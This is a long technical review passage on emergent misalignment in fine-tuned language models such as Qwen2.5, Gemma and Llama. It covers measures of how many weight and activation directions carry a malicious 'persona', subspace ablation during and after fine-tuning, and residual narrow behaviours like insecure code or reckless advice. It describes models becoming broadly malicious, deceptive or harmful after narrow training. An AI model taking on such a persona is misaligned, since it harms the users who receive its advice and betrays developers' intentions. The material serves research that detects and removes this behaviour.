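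Nadaf built this second core from the weight changes of the three published advice organisms, using the matrices that write to the residual stream in layers 12 to 35. Nadaf then moved the original model's weights a small distance ε along a direction and measured how much its next-token predictions on a set of reference texts changed. The change grows roughly as cε², where c is the curvature. A direction with a large c is called stiff, because a small movement along it changes the predictions a lot.

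The participation ratio here uses the same formula, with curvatures in place of variances, and its maximum is 8. The random core scored 7.12, so its eight directions were about equally stiff. The persona core scored only 3.55 because a few of its directions were much stiffer than the rest. Its stiffest direction had about 21 times the curvature of its flattest.

A low ratio could also mean that some directions had no curvature, so fine-tuning could move the weights along them freely. Nadaf ruled this out by finding that the flattest direction of the persona core had about three times the curvature of the flattest direction in the random core, and that the persona core's total curvature was 6.9 times as high.

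The 3.55 measures how unevenly the model's predictions respond to certain weight changes, and is weak evidence of how many directions an ablation would have to remove. The stiff directions may not be the ones that cause misalignment, and Nadaf did not test whether harmless fine-tuning also moves weights along stiff directions. Nadaf also has not measured any overlap between the core in weight space and the persona subspace in the activations, and acknowledges that treating them as two aspects of one structure is an interpretation.

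### The rank of the weight change

Drake and Eberstadt measured dimension in the weights more directly, by testing how much of a weight change they could discard before the misalignment went with it. Full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by some ΔW, which singular value decomposition splits into pieces of rank one:

ΔW = σ₁b₁a₁ᵀ + σ₂b₂a₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction aᵢ and adds output along one direction bᵢ, and the pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. Drake and Eberstadt took the weight change from training Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, added only its R largest pieces to the original weights, and tested the resulting model.

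As the rank R increased from 1 to 256, misalignment rose steadily, then levelled off near the full model's rate of about 22%. A model trained on good medical advice stayed near zero at the four ranks tested. The paper describes the misalignment as distributed and high-rank, although only one model was trained for each condition.

The same procedure revealed little about insecure code, because the full model was hardly misaligned. The truncated versions gave at most about 1.5% misaligned answers, and versions trained on secure code had similar rates. The activations of the truncated insecure-code models pointed slightly away from the persona direction at every rank, with cosines of about −0.12 at R = 1 and −0.08 for the full change, so truncation did not uncover a hidden shift toward the persona.

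The steady rise in the medical model suggests that many pieces of the weight change contribute to its misalignment, but it doesn't show that the misalignment needs equally many directions in the residual stream. For one thing, Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with seven large weight matrices in each, so if Drake and Eberstadt truncated each matrix separately, R = 1 still leaves 448 pieces.

Several pieces can also act through one activation direction. Suppose one piece responds to questions about money and writes (1, 1), and another responds to questions about power and writes (1, −1). The weight change has rank two, but both pieces write the same amount along v = (1, 0). If v is what makes the answers bad, ablating it stops both pieces from making them bad.

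The order of the pieces is another problem, because the largest changes to the weights may not matter most for broad misalignment. If the first 20 pieces made the model give bad medical advice and the 21st made it malicious in general, the truncated model wouldn't show broad misalignment until R reached 21, even though only one piece caused it. The medical model's curve rose too steadily to fit this extreme case, but a milder version would still make the misalignment look higher-dimensional than it is.

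At the other extreme, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues and Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, which modifies one weight matrix and can change its output along only one direction. This is compatible with the truncation result because a rank-one adapter learns the solution that works best within its limit, while truncation removes most of a solution that the model has already learned without a limit.

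Misalignment can also fall as adapter rank rises. When Drake and Eberstadt trained LoRA adapters on insecure code, again with Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. They argue that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training falls back on a persona the model already has. The pattern didn't appear in their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

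Gulati and Raval found the opposite with Gemma. The average misalignment score rose from 39.1 at rank 8 to 70.7 at rank 128 on questions about images, and from 1.2 to 41.2 on text-only questions. The image questions already showed substantial misalignment at rank 8, but a text-only test would have suggested that this rank was too low to cause it. The smallest rank at which misalignment appears therefore depends on the model, the training data and the test questions.

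### Shared parameter subspaces

Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, compared the weight changes that different harmful datasets produce. The changes had relatively high cosine similarities, and they shared lower-dimensional subspaces. Blending the weights of two misaligned models, as in

W = W₀ + (1 − t)ΔW₁ + tΔW₂

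with t between 0 and 1, gave models that were still coherent and broadly misaligned. Arturi and colleagues conclude that different narrow tasks lead training to the same set of directions in weight space.

Successful blending of two weight changes is good evidence that they share directions, but it doesn't show how many. They could share one direction or fifty and still blend well. Blending could even succeed with no shared directions, if half of each change were enough to cause some misalignment.

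An experiment by Nadaf fits the idea that the changes draw on the same parameters. Nadaf added together four adapters, each trained on one subject, without further training. The combined model's log-probability for misaligned answers rose by 115.6 nats, a smaller rise than three of the four adapters produced on their own. If each adapter had contributed misalignment in a separate direction, the sum should have been larger. But the measure is crude. It saturates quickly, and training on a mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2 nats, almost as much.

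### Enough to cause it and enough to remove it

The number of directions that can cause misalignment may differ from the number that researchers must remove to stop it. Suppose fine-tuning shifts activations along three directions, which add 4, 3 and 2 points to a score, and the model gives a bad answer when the score passes a threshold.

If the threshold is 2.5, the first direction can cause a bad answer on its own. Removing it leaves 5 points, which is still enough, so an ablation has to remove two directions. If the threshold is 8, a bad answer requires all three directions, and removing any one prevents it. The shift has three dimensions in both cases, but an experimenter who induces misalignment would count one at a threshold of 2.5 and three at 8, while an experimenter who removes it would count two at 2.5 and one at 8.

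Nadaf's results look more like the low-threshold case. Injecting only the leading direction of the four at each of three layers made up to 45.4% of a healthy model's answers misaligned, more than the 27.7% for a comparable fine-tuned organism. Yet projecting out all four directions at the same layers left most of a finished organism's misalignment in place.

The comparison somewhat favors injection over ablation. At the highest strength that kept answers coherent, the injected vector was 30% as long as a typical activation at each layer, which may be a larger shift than fine-tuning produces. The ablation also didn't stop later layers from reintroducing the persona. When Soligo and colleagues removed one direction at every layer, only 1.5% of the misalignment remained. This suggests that changing a single direction is sometimes nearly enough to remove misalignment as well as to cause it.

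A model organism trained with a rank-one adapter can't show how many directions an ablation needs, because later layers may turn the adapter's single output direction into several different changes to the activations. The reverse can also happen. The misalignment in the full medical fine-tune depends on many parts of the weight change, but ablating one direction over a band of layers removed about half of that misalignment.

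### Estimating the number from behaviour

The most direct way to estimate residual misalignment would be to ablate more and more directions and plot how much misalignment remains. Researchers would order the candidate directions, project out the first, then the first two, four, eight and so on, and measure the surviving fraction S each time. They would find and order the directions with one set of questions and test the ablations with another, because directions chosen to suit the test questions would make the curve fall too fast.

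Suppose S falls to 0.4 after one direction is removed, 0.1 after two and 0.02 after four, and then stays there. The misalignment would depend on roughly two to four directions at the layers in question. If S instead levelled off at 0.3 however many directions were removed, the curve wouldn't show how many directions carry the misalignment. The remaining misalignment might lie in directions outside the candidate set or come from weakened assistant features, which no projection can restore.

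Each point needs a control with the same number of random directions, because removing more directions does more damage whatever they represent. A control that matches only the number may do too little damage. Four random directions out of 5,120 hold on average 0.08% of an activation's squared length, while directions that the model uses heavily can hold far more. Nadaf raises this problem with the random control in the persona experiments, which matched the number of directions and the layers but not the share of the activations removed. The difference in the share removed would be much larger in a curve that ran to 10 or 20 high-variance directions. Random subspaces that hold the same share of the activations would be a better control. Each point should also come with the share of answers that were coherent.

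No published curve appears to show how emergent misalignment changes with the number of directions removed. Nadaf's ablation of an already trained model organism comes closest, since it includes a random control of matching rank, but it tests only four directions per layer. Early work described refusal as a single direction, but researchers have since found that it involves several dimensions, so it wouldn't be surprising if misalignment did too.

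Measuring the curve precisely would take many samples, especially near its end. If an organism starts with a misalignment rate of 21% and removing an extra direction lowers S from 0.30 to 0.25, the rate falls from 6.3% to 5.25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 7,700 independent answers at each point, nearly ten times the 800 that Drake and Eberstadt used per condition.

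A single curve may also obscure differences between kinds of misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in 104 fine-tuned models. The misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions left 40.5% of the variation in the models' scores on these behaviours unexplained, and it predicted deception especially poorly. If a second direction mattered mainly for deception, projecting it out might barely change the overall rate, so one direction would appear to be enough. Plotting S separately for each behaviour would reveal such an effect.

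## Removing several directions at once

If misalignment involves several dimensions, projecting out several directions should leave less of it than projecting out one. The formula barely changes, but the directions are harder to choose, and results so far depend heavily on whether researchers remove them during fine-tuning or afterwards.

### The algorithm

Subspace ablation removes each activation's entire component in the space that a set of directions spans. It has four steps:

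1. Collect candidate directions using one set of questions.
2. Orthonormalise them, which means replacing them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. These vectors are the columns of a matrix Q.
3. At each chosen layer and every token position, replace the activation: h ← h − QQᵀh.
4. Choose the layers and the number of directions on a second set of questions, then measure the residual misalignment on a third.

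Qᵀh contains the activation's components along the columns of Q, and multiplying these by Q gives the vector to subtract from h. If Q has one column, this is the same as ablating a single direction. Nadaf computes Qᵀh first, which avoids building QQᵀ, a matrix with 26 million entries when the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions.

The simplest way to orthonormalise is to keep the first direction, subtract from the second its component along the first, rescale the remainder to unit length, and continue down the list. This works badly when two candidates are nearly identical. If their cosine is 0.98, the remainder has a length of only 0.2, so rescaling multiplies any estimation error in it by five. A singular value decomposition of the candidates is safer, because researchers can drop the directions with very small singular values.

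### Why removing directions in turn fails

It might seem simpler to skip the second step and remove the original directions one after another, but this fails if they overlap. Take u = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Removing u leaves (0, 1). The dot product of (0, 1) with w is 0.8, so removing w gives

(0, 1) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.36)

The result has a component of −0.48 along u, although the first step removed u completely. Because w has a component along u, subtracting a multiple of w puts some of u back, here with the opposite sign. Removing w first and then u gives a different result, (0, −0.6).

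Repeating the two removals shrinks what is left only gradually. Each further removal multiplies the remaining length by the cosine between the directions, which is 0.6 here. If the cosine were 0.95, ten further removals would still leave about 60% of the length.

Orthonormalising u and w gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and projecting out both takes h to (0, 0) in one step. In a real residual stream, this would remove only the component in that plane. Persona directions often overlap, so the problem isn't rare. In Olmo, for example, the medical and financial directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77.

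### Choosing the rank and layers

A search over many ranks and layers will find some settings that look good by luck. If researchers test ten settings on 400 independent answers each, and every setting leaves a true misalignment rate of 10%, the lowest measured rate will be about 7.7% on average. Reporting that rate would overstate the ablation's effect.

The directions can also overfit the data used to find them. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors in language models, removing three directions from the activations cut the accuracy of a classifier reading them from 51.4% to 25.8%, which is below chance, while removing random directions had no effect. But when the directions were fitted on one part of the data and tested on another, removing them changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

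The random control didn't reveal this problem because random directions aren't fitted to any data. An experiment on misalignment therefore needs both held-out questions and a random control.

### Where the directions come from

The directions to remove can be singular vectors of a set of activations. Gulati and Raval argue that if misalignment occupies few dimensions, a correction needs to change only a small part of the model's representation space. But the top singular vectors may represent the subject of a question or a skill the model needs. Nadaf's matched contrasts reduce the risk of removing such directions.

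Another approach is to take one mean-difference direction from each of several organisms trained on different data and pool them into one subspace. This would cover more kinds of misalignment, but removing an extra direction can also make misalignment worse. Li and colleagues found that ablating the insecure-code direction in a medical organism raised its misalignment rate. Ablating a subspace that contains both the medical and insecure-code directions would remove that same component, and nobody seems to have tested whether the benefit of removing the medical direction would outweigh the harm.

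Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret, but they need careful selection. *BLOCK-EM* started with the 250 features that fine-tuning had strengthened most and the 250 it had weakened most. It then used steering to test whether each feature could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one, and kept 20. Constraining these 20 during fine-tuning reduced misalignment, but constraining 20 random features did not. Constraining the 20 features whose activity had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, reduced misalignment only partially.

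Some of those 20 features would not be suitable for a projection. *BLOCK-EM* penalises further weakening of the features that weakened during fine-tuning and further strengthening of the others, whereas a projection sets both kinds to zero. If a weakened feature protects against misalignment, a projection would remove the protection that remained after fine-tuning.

The fourth source is the ablated model itself. Researchers project out a first direction, sample new answers, compute a new mean difference from the misaligned answers that remain, add it to Q, and repeat. They need new answers because the original data can't yield a second direction at the same layer. Iterative nullspace projection, an older technique that Nadaf lists among the precursors of this method, similarly trains a classifier to detect a concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and trains another on what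 is left.

Re-extraction targets what the earlier directions missed, but as it succeeds, misaligned answers become rarer and collecting enough of them takes more samples. At a residual rate of 0.5%, collecting 38 misaligned answers, the fewest that Drake and Eberstadt used for a direction, would take about 7,600 samples.

### Projecting a subspace out of a finished organism

Nadaf ran the fullest test of subspace ablation, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf derived the persona subspace from the original model, using the contrast between speakers described earlier. The subspace had up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf saved it before training any of the models in the experiment, so misaligned answers could not have influenced the choice of directions.

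The first part of the experiment used a published model organism with a misalignment rate of 27.9%. Projecting out the subspace while the model generated its answers lowered the rate to 17.7%. Nadaf reports this as a 36.0% reduction, with a 95% interval from 16.6% to 51.9%. (The calculation seems to use 27.7%, the rate for Nadaf's own fine-tuned models, as the baseline, but this makes little difference.) Projecting out a random subspace gave a rate of 28.2%, reported as a 1.6% increase.

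Removing the persona subspace therefore has a specific effect, but most of the misalignment remains. The interval for the remaining share runs from about half to five sixths.

### Projecting it out during fine-tuning

In the second part, Nadaf trained new model organisms on reckless financial advice while projecting out the same subspace on every forward pass. Nadaf then tested the models with the projection switched off. Their misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% for models trained without the projection and 27.5% for models trained with a random subspace projected out.

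| When the projection applied | Subspace removed | Answers judged | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| While generating | None | 700 | 27.9% |
| While generating | Persona | 700 | 17.7% |
| While generating | Random | 700 | 28.2% |
| Throughout fine-tuning | None | 2,100 | 27.7% |
| Throughout fine-tuning | Persona | 2,100 | 0.0% |
| Throughout fine-tuning | Random | 2,100 | 27.5% |

The first three rows are for one finished model organism, and each of the other rows combines three training runs. All the rates are averages over the same 83 questions.

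With the projection, none of the 83 questions produced a misaligned answer, although 58 had done so in the ordinary organism. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so incoherent text doesn't explain the lack of misaligned answers. When the training data was extreme-sports advice, the rate of misaligned answers was again 0.0%, compared with 25.9% without the projection. After a second pass through the financial data, it was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the projection.

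### Why timing may matter

Fine-tuning normally strengthens the persona if doing so makes the bad advice in the training data more likely. A projection during training removes the persona component at layers 18, 24 and 30, so it can't help later layers predict the advice. The projection also acts on the gradients, the signals that determine how each weight changes, so earlier layers receive no signal through the removed directions.

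A fully trained model organism may have learned several ways of producing a misaligned answer, and projecting out the persona subspace blocks only those that depend on that subspace. Nadaf leaves open whether the remaining ways or a weaker intervention during generation explain the gap between 36% and 100%.

Another result is relevant to the second explanation. Nadaf made another organism with a single steering direction, and projecting out the persona subspace during generation left no misaligned answers among 2,800. The projection can therefore remove all measured misalignment from a model with a simple route to it. But if the steering direction lies mostly inside the persona subspace, the projection only cancels the steering, and the result would be weak evidence about organisms made by ordinary fine-tuning.

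In the ordinary organism, misalignment had already reached 30.0% a quarter of the way through training, and it ended at 27.7%. Projecting the subspace out of each checkpoint during generation would show whether the share of misalignment that survives grows as training continues. If it does, the model is probably developing other routes to misalignment.

A third possibility is that Nadaf's models, which were trained with the projection on, learned the bad advice in a form that works only when the persona component is missing. Turning the projection off for the test questions restored that component, which could have hidden what the models had learned. Testing the same models with the projection on would check this.

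### What the controls rule out

The random control rules out the possibility that removing any four dimensions at those layers would have the same effect. But it wasn't matched for the share of the activations removed, and Nadaf ran no control that was. Nadaf had decided in advance to make steering the main experiment if the model's activations barely used the persona subspace. The subspace passed that check, which means at least one of its directions had a typical component of at least 5% of the activation's length, compared with about 0.9% for a random direction. The persona projection therefore removed a larger share of the activations, and that alone could explain some of its effect.

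The control also used the same random subspace in all three training runs, so its results show how much outcomes vary between runs but not between random subspaces.

Projecting out the persona subspace might also prevent misalignment by changing how the model plays its usual assistant character. The subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction for that character, so the projection may have removed about a third of the assistant direction's squared length (0.565² ≈ 0.32). To test this, Nadaf removed the overlap from the subspace before training, so that the new projection left the assistant direction untouched. Misalignment was still 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the ordinary organism. The overlap therefore isn't needed to prevent misalignment. This version had only one training run, and Nadaf did not repeat the test on a finished organism,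 where most of the misalignment survives.

### The collapse of the narrow behaviour

An ideal intervention would stop the broad misalignment and still let the model learn the narrow task. Here that task is giving reckless financial advice, which stands in for whatever a developer is trying to teach. Nadaf measured how well the model learned it by narrow adherence, the share of answers on the training subject that show the trained behaviour, and decided before the experiment that adherence should fall by no more than 0.05. It fell from 0.902 to 0.000.

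The adherence score can't show that the projection blocked learning altogether. Nadaf counts an answer as adhering if it is about finance, is coherent and has an alignment score below 50. The measure of broad misalignment uses the same alignment scale for answers on other subjects, with a threshold of 30. Anything that raises alignment scores on all subjects will therefore push both measures towards zero.

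Suppose the ordinary organism's answers score 20 for alignment on an unrelated question and 30 on a financial one, and the projection raises both scores to 90. The first answer stops counting as misaligned and the second stops counting as adhering. Both changes come from the same rise in alignment, so the drop in adherence isn't separate evidence about what the model learned.

The harmless control has the same flaw in reverse. A model trained on good advice kept an adherence of 1.000 under the projection, but its answers count as adherent if their alignment score is 50 or more, so high alignment scores guarantee this result. Adherence also stayed high, at 0.894, under the random projection, which hardly changed alignment.

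The ordinary organism's adherence rate was calculated from 824 answers and the projected model's from 236, because the projected model gave fewer coherent answers about finance.

Two interpretations remain. The projection may have removed a structure specific to misalignment, with reckless financial advice as one of the things that depended on it. Or it may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, which would also damage harmless uses such as writing a villain's dialogue. Nadaf had a set of 120 prompts that tests whether a model can still write such characters on request. This set could help distinguish between these interpretations, but Nadaf did not use it on this model or test the model's general abilities.

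### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Before Nadaf's experiment, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025, which projects out several directions during training. They find candidate directions using principal component analysis, which orders directions by variance, or a sparse autoencoder. A person then interprets the candidates and chooses which to remove. They fine-tune the model with the chosen directions projected out, then test it without the projection.

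Drake and Eberstadt report that removing several directions at once reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using directions from principal component analysis, which left about 10% of it. In Mistral-Small-24B, the reduction was about sixfold, which left about 17%. Nadaf cautions that no single experiment in this work produced the tenfold figure, and that results varied several-fold with the model and the source of the directions.

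The method needs a person to choose which directions to remove. According to Nadaf, when Casademunt and colleagues removed the leading principal components without interpreting them, the misalignment disappeared, but so did the model's ability to do the intended task. This is the weakness of singular vectors in practice, since the largest ones carried something the task needed.

The method also requires a misaligned model, because it finds the directions by comparing that model with the original. Nadaf's subspace comes from the original model alone, which would help a developer trying to prevent misalignment before it occurs. Adding harmless examples to the training data is a simpler alternative to both. Casademunt and colleagues found that 100 such examples worked as well as their method, so their method is mainly useful when developers can't change the data.

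Drake and Eberstadt tried the same kind of training with only one direction. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code using LoRA and projected the persona direction out of a band of late layers. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, about a third of the 4.75% rate after ordinary training. Projecting out a random direction instead gave a rate of 4.4%.

Their model kept most of the narrow skill, writing insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the random control. This measure is more informative than Nadaf's because it is based on the security of the code, whereas Nadaf's uses the same alignment score that defines broad misalignment. The result suggests that removing a persona direction during training doesn't always remove the narrow behaviour, at least when that behaviour is covert, but each version had only one training run.

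### Whether several directions beat one

In the training results, removing more directions seems to leave less misalignment. About 34% of the misalignment remained after Drake and Eberstadt removed one direction, 10 to 17% after Casademunt and colleagues removed several, and none after Nadaf removed up to four at each of three layers. But the studies also used different models, training data and methods of finding directions, and any of these differences could explain the pattern.

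No published study appears to have compared removing one direction with removing several on the same misaligned model at equal coherence. Nadaf's experiment never projects out only the leading direction, at either timing, so it can't show whether the other three dimensions contributed anything.

The closest test is in *BLOCK-EM*, which varied the number of constrained features from 1 to 20 while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice. Misalignment fell as the number grew, with a sharp drop at about 13. That drop seems to depend on constraining enough features together, because constraining only the three features added when the set grew from 10 to 13 had a weak effect.

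The comparison in *BLOCK-EM* is reasonable evidence that one feature isn't enough in this setting, but it doesn't settle the question for ablation. *BLOCK-EM* adds a penalty to the training loss, so a constrained feature can still move if that reduces the rest of the loss enough, whereas a projection removes it completely. Each added feature also adds a term to the penalty, so the total constraint becomes stronger as well as broader. The comparison also doesn't hold coherence equal across the different numbers of features.

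Larger feature sets weren't always better. In another comparison, *BLOCK-EM* best balanced low misalignment with good task performance when it used 42 features rather than 20 or 100, although the paper's figures for that result are inconsistent. A strong penalty on a large set could also make training unstable.

The results for finished organisms appear to show the opposite. Removing one direction at every layer left Soligo and colleagues' organism with 1.5% of its misalignment, while Nadaf's projection at three layers left 64%. The number of layers could explain this difference, but so could the source of the directions. Soligo and colleagues used the misaligned organism's own answers, while Nadaf used the original model's processing of two speaker descriptions.

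Measuring how much of the organism's own mean-difference direction lies inside the subspace would help to separate these explanations. If v is that direction, scaled to unit length, ‖Qᵀv‖² is the share of its squared length inside the subspace. A share of 0.4 would mean the projection leaves 60% of v's squared length in place, and the extra dimensions might not make up for that. A share near 1 would make the choice of layers a more likely explanation.

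Researchers could directly compare three ablations in one organism, at the same layers: v alone, v with three further misalignment directions, and v with three random directions. If the three further misalignment directions carry some of the remaining misalignment, ablating them with v should leave less of it than either of the other two ablations.

Removing four directions will often damage coherence more than removing one, so the comparison also needs an adjustable strength:

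h ← h − βQQᵀh

β ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (full ablation). Researchers can plot misalignment against coherence as β increases for each condition, then compare the curves at the same level of coherence.

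## What the remaining behaviour looks like

A residual misalignment rate measures how often an ablated model still misbehaves on a set of questions, but not what it does. A model with a 2% rate might occasionally praise a dictator, or it might answer general questions almost perfectly but give dangerous advice to most people who ask about their medicines.

### Broad, narrow and near-topic harm

Three kinds of harmful behaviour can remain after an ablation. A model trained on bad medical advice may still give malicious answers about politics or money, though less often than before. It may still give bad medical advice, the narrow behaviour it was trained on. It may also give harmful answers on topics close to medicine, such as dieting or sports injuries.

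Harmful answers that stay near the training topic are easy to mistake for broad misalignment when the model brings up that topic itself. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, an online post about a class project at Georgia Tech, describes a model trained on risky financial advice that offers more of it in reply to "What is your wish?" The standard method counts this answer as broad misalignment because the question has nothing to do with finance. The post treats it as closer to overfitting and reserves the term "emergent misalignment" for a general change of character, such as hostility to humans on any subject.

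The project fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ordinary datasets from fields such as medicine, finance, customer support and fiction. It then asked each model Betley and colleagues' 48 preregistered questions 15 times. The standard judge flagged many answers that didn't seem malicious. The fiction model drifted into storytelling when asked serious questions, and the customer-support model said it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which looks more like ignorance than malice.

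The project then gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to count only a general change of character as misalignment, and the misalignment rates fell. But these instructions may also lead the judge to accept innocent explanations for some real misalignment.

Betley replied to the post that the distinction matters most when researchers compare models, since one model may look more misaligned only because its training topic leaks into more of its answers. The same problem arises when comparing a model organism with its ablated version, because the ablation could lower the measured rate of misalignment by stopping the leaks while leaving the malicious character intact.

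Nadaf has a judge label near-topic answers and leaves them out of the misalignment rate. Excluding them can change the rate considerably. When Nadaf added the persona direction to a healthy model, the rate at the highest coherent strength was 45.4% without near-topic answers and 58.3% with them, although the second figure also averages over answers instead of questions.

The misalignment rate rose by 2.21 per unit of steering strength under Nadaf's usual method, by about 2.56 when averaged over answers, and by 2.97 when near-topic answers counted too. Near-topic answers therefore explain roughly half of the difference between the first and last figures. Nadaf's 17.7% for a finished organism with its persona subspace removed also excludes near-topic answers, so the organism's total rate of harmful answers was probably higher.

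### What studies publish about ablated models

Published sample answers from ablated organisms are hard to find, as are their misalignment rates on individual questions. Drake and Eberstadt plot the rate on each of the eight standard questions for their bad-medical organism, whose misaligned answers were spread across the questions, but they give only an overall rate of 9.8% for the ablated version. Li and colleagues also give only an overall rate for each ablation. The sample answers in the Georgia Tech post come from fine-tuned models that had not been ablated.

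Different outcomes can produce the same overall rate. Nadaf's ordinary organism gave misaligned answers to 58 of 83 questions and had an average rate of 27.7%, so its rate on those 58 questions was about 40%. If an ablation lowers the average to 17.7%, all 58 questions may have fallen to about 25%, or 21 of them may have fallen to zero while the other 37 stayed at 40%. The first outcome would suggest that the ablation weakened one general tendency, and the second that the model gives misaligned answers to some questions without using the ablated directions at all.

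Such a comparison looks feasible because the rates on individual questions seem fairly stable. When Nadaf projected out a random subspace during training, the models had nearly the same profile as the ordinary organism, including a rate of 48% on the question where it was highest. Removing the persona subspace during training instead gave a rate of zero on every question. Nadaf notes that either removing a shared route or raising alignment uniformly would produce this pattern.

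### Narrow behaviour after ablation during LoRA training

In the LoRA run described earlier, Drake and Eberstadt projected out the persona direction while training on insecure code, which cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Projecting out a random direction cut it only to 4.4%.

The effect also appears among coherent prose answers alone, where the misalignment rate was 2.0% with the persona direction removed and 5.1% with a random direction removed. Prose answers were checked separately because a model trained on code sometimes answers general questions with code, which could lower the misalignment rate without making the model better aligned.

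The narrow behaviour also seemed to remain. Insecure code appeared in 8.0% of coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the random control. That gap could be due to chance even if each figure came from 800 answers.

Two of Drake and Eberstadt's other results make it less certain that the narrow behaviour survives. After ordinary LoRA training, 27.8% of the coherent code was insecure. If they counted all three models in the same way, projecting out either the persona direction or the random direction removed more than 60% of the narrow behaviour. Projecting out the random direction removed nearly as much as projecting out the persona direction, so the loss would come from projecting during training in general.

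The other result is a rate of 9.7% for a model trained on secure code by full fine-tuning. The training method was different, but the figure suggests that 8.0% may be no more than a model would produce without learning to write insecure code. The experiment is good evidence that removing the persona direction reduces the narrow behaviour little more than removing a random direction does, but weaker evidence that the insecure coding skill remained intact.

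### LoRA, full fine-tuning and rank

Narrow and broad behaviour can also separate without any ablation. Drake and Eberstadt found broad misalignment rates of 3.4% after LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The same contrast appears in the base model, at 1.84% and 0.06%. They also compared each version with a control trained on secure code. The LoRA model's rate was 3.3 points higher than its control's (95% interval 0.8 to 6.3), while the fully fine-tuned model's was 0.16 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero.

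The fully fine-tuned model's code answers could have masked its misalignment. To check this, Drake and Eberstadt prompted a similar model, the fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose answers to about 90%. Only 2 of 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned in the plain-text format, and 2 of 129 in the chat format.

In tests of the fully fine-tuned 32B model at eight points in training, broad misalignment was 0.75% at the first checkpoint, when most answers were still prose, and never rose above that. But the insecure-code rate rose from 3.1% to 13.9% by the fourth checkpoint. The model therefore doesn't appear to have first become malicious and later narrowed its misbehaviour to code.

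However, the secure-code control had an insecure-code rate of 17.2% at one checkpoint, so this measure is noisy. The code's average security score separates the two models more clearly. From the second checkpoint onwards, it was always lower for the model trained on insecure code.

LoRA models show a related pattern as the rank of the adapter increases:

| LoRA rank | Broad misalignment, all answers | Broad misalignment, coherent prose | Insecure code |
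|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The prose column shows that a switch to answering in code can't explain the fall in broad misalignment. The rate of insecure code generally rises with rank, but it is the same at rank 32 as at rank 1. The dip at rank 32 may be noise, since each rank had only one training run. The 1.4% at rank 32 is far below the 27.8% that Drake and Eberstadt report for another rank-32 model, probably because the two figures use different denominators.

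Gemma-2-27B gives a clearer example of narrow behaviour with little broad misalignment. About 21% of the code it wrote after training on insecure code was insecure, compared with 10% for the secure-code control. Its broad misalignment rate was 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the control, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

A low rate of broad misalignment is therefore weak evidence that the narrow behaviour is gone. This applies to any intervention, including an ablation that appears to have worked completely.

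### When narrow and broad behaviour share a route

In Nadaf's main experiment, the narrow behaviour disappeared along with the broad misalignment (adherence fell from 0.902 to 0.000), although both measures depend on the same alignment score. Restricting weight changes to the persona subspace reduced both broad misalignment and adherence, which fell from 0.801 to 0.507, while blocking changes within that subspace barely affected either. None of Nadaf's models became much better aligned while still giving reckless advice. By contrast, *BLOCK-EM* suppressed broad misalignment in models that still learned to give bad advice, so bad advice doesn't always depend on the same features as broad misalignment.

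Drake and Eberstadt offer a possible explanation for when the two go together. They measured how the training loss (how poorly the model predicts the training answers) changes as activations move along the persona direction. A negative slope means the persona makes those answers easier to predict.

Before fine-tuning, the slope along the persona direction was −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code, while the slope along a random direction was about zero. The persona therefore helped the model predict insecure code, but most of this effect wasn't specific to insecurity. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was only −0.004. The model had apparently learned another way to write the code and no longer relied on the persona.

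For models fully fine-tuned on bad advice, the slope was larger, and its size tracked the amount of broad misalignment:

| Training data | Size of slope after full fine-tuning | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Four values have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into the right order at random, and Drake and Eberstadt call the result tentative. If it holds, narrow and broad behaviour depend on the same mechanism when the finished model still uses the persona to produce its training answers, so ablating the persona direction should weaken both. When the slope is near zero, the ablation should leave the narrow behaviour unchanged.

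This makes sense for advice, because giving reckless advice is part of what a reckless character does, whereas someone can write a careless database query without being malicious. But more openly harmful training data didn't always cause more broad misalignment. A judge rated the sports advice the most explicitly harmful of the four datasets, yet it caused less misalignment than the medical or financial advice.

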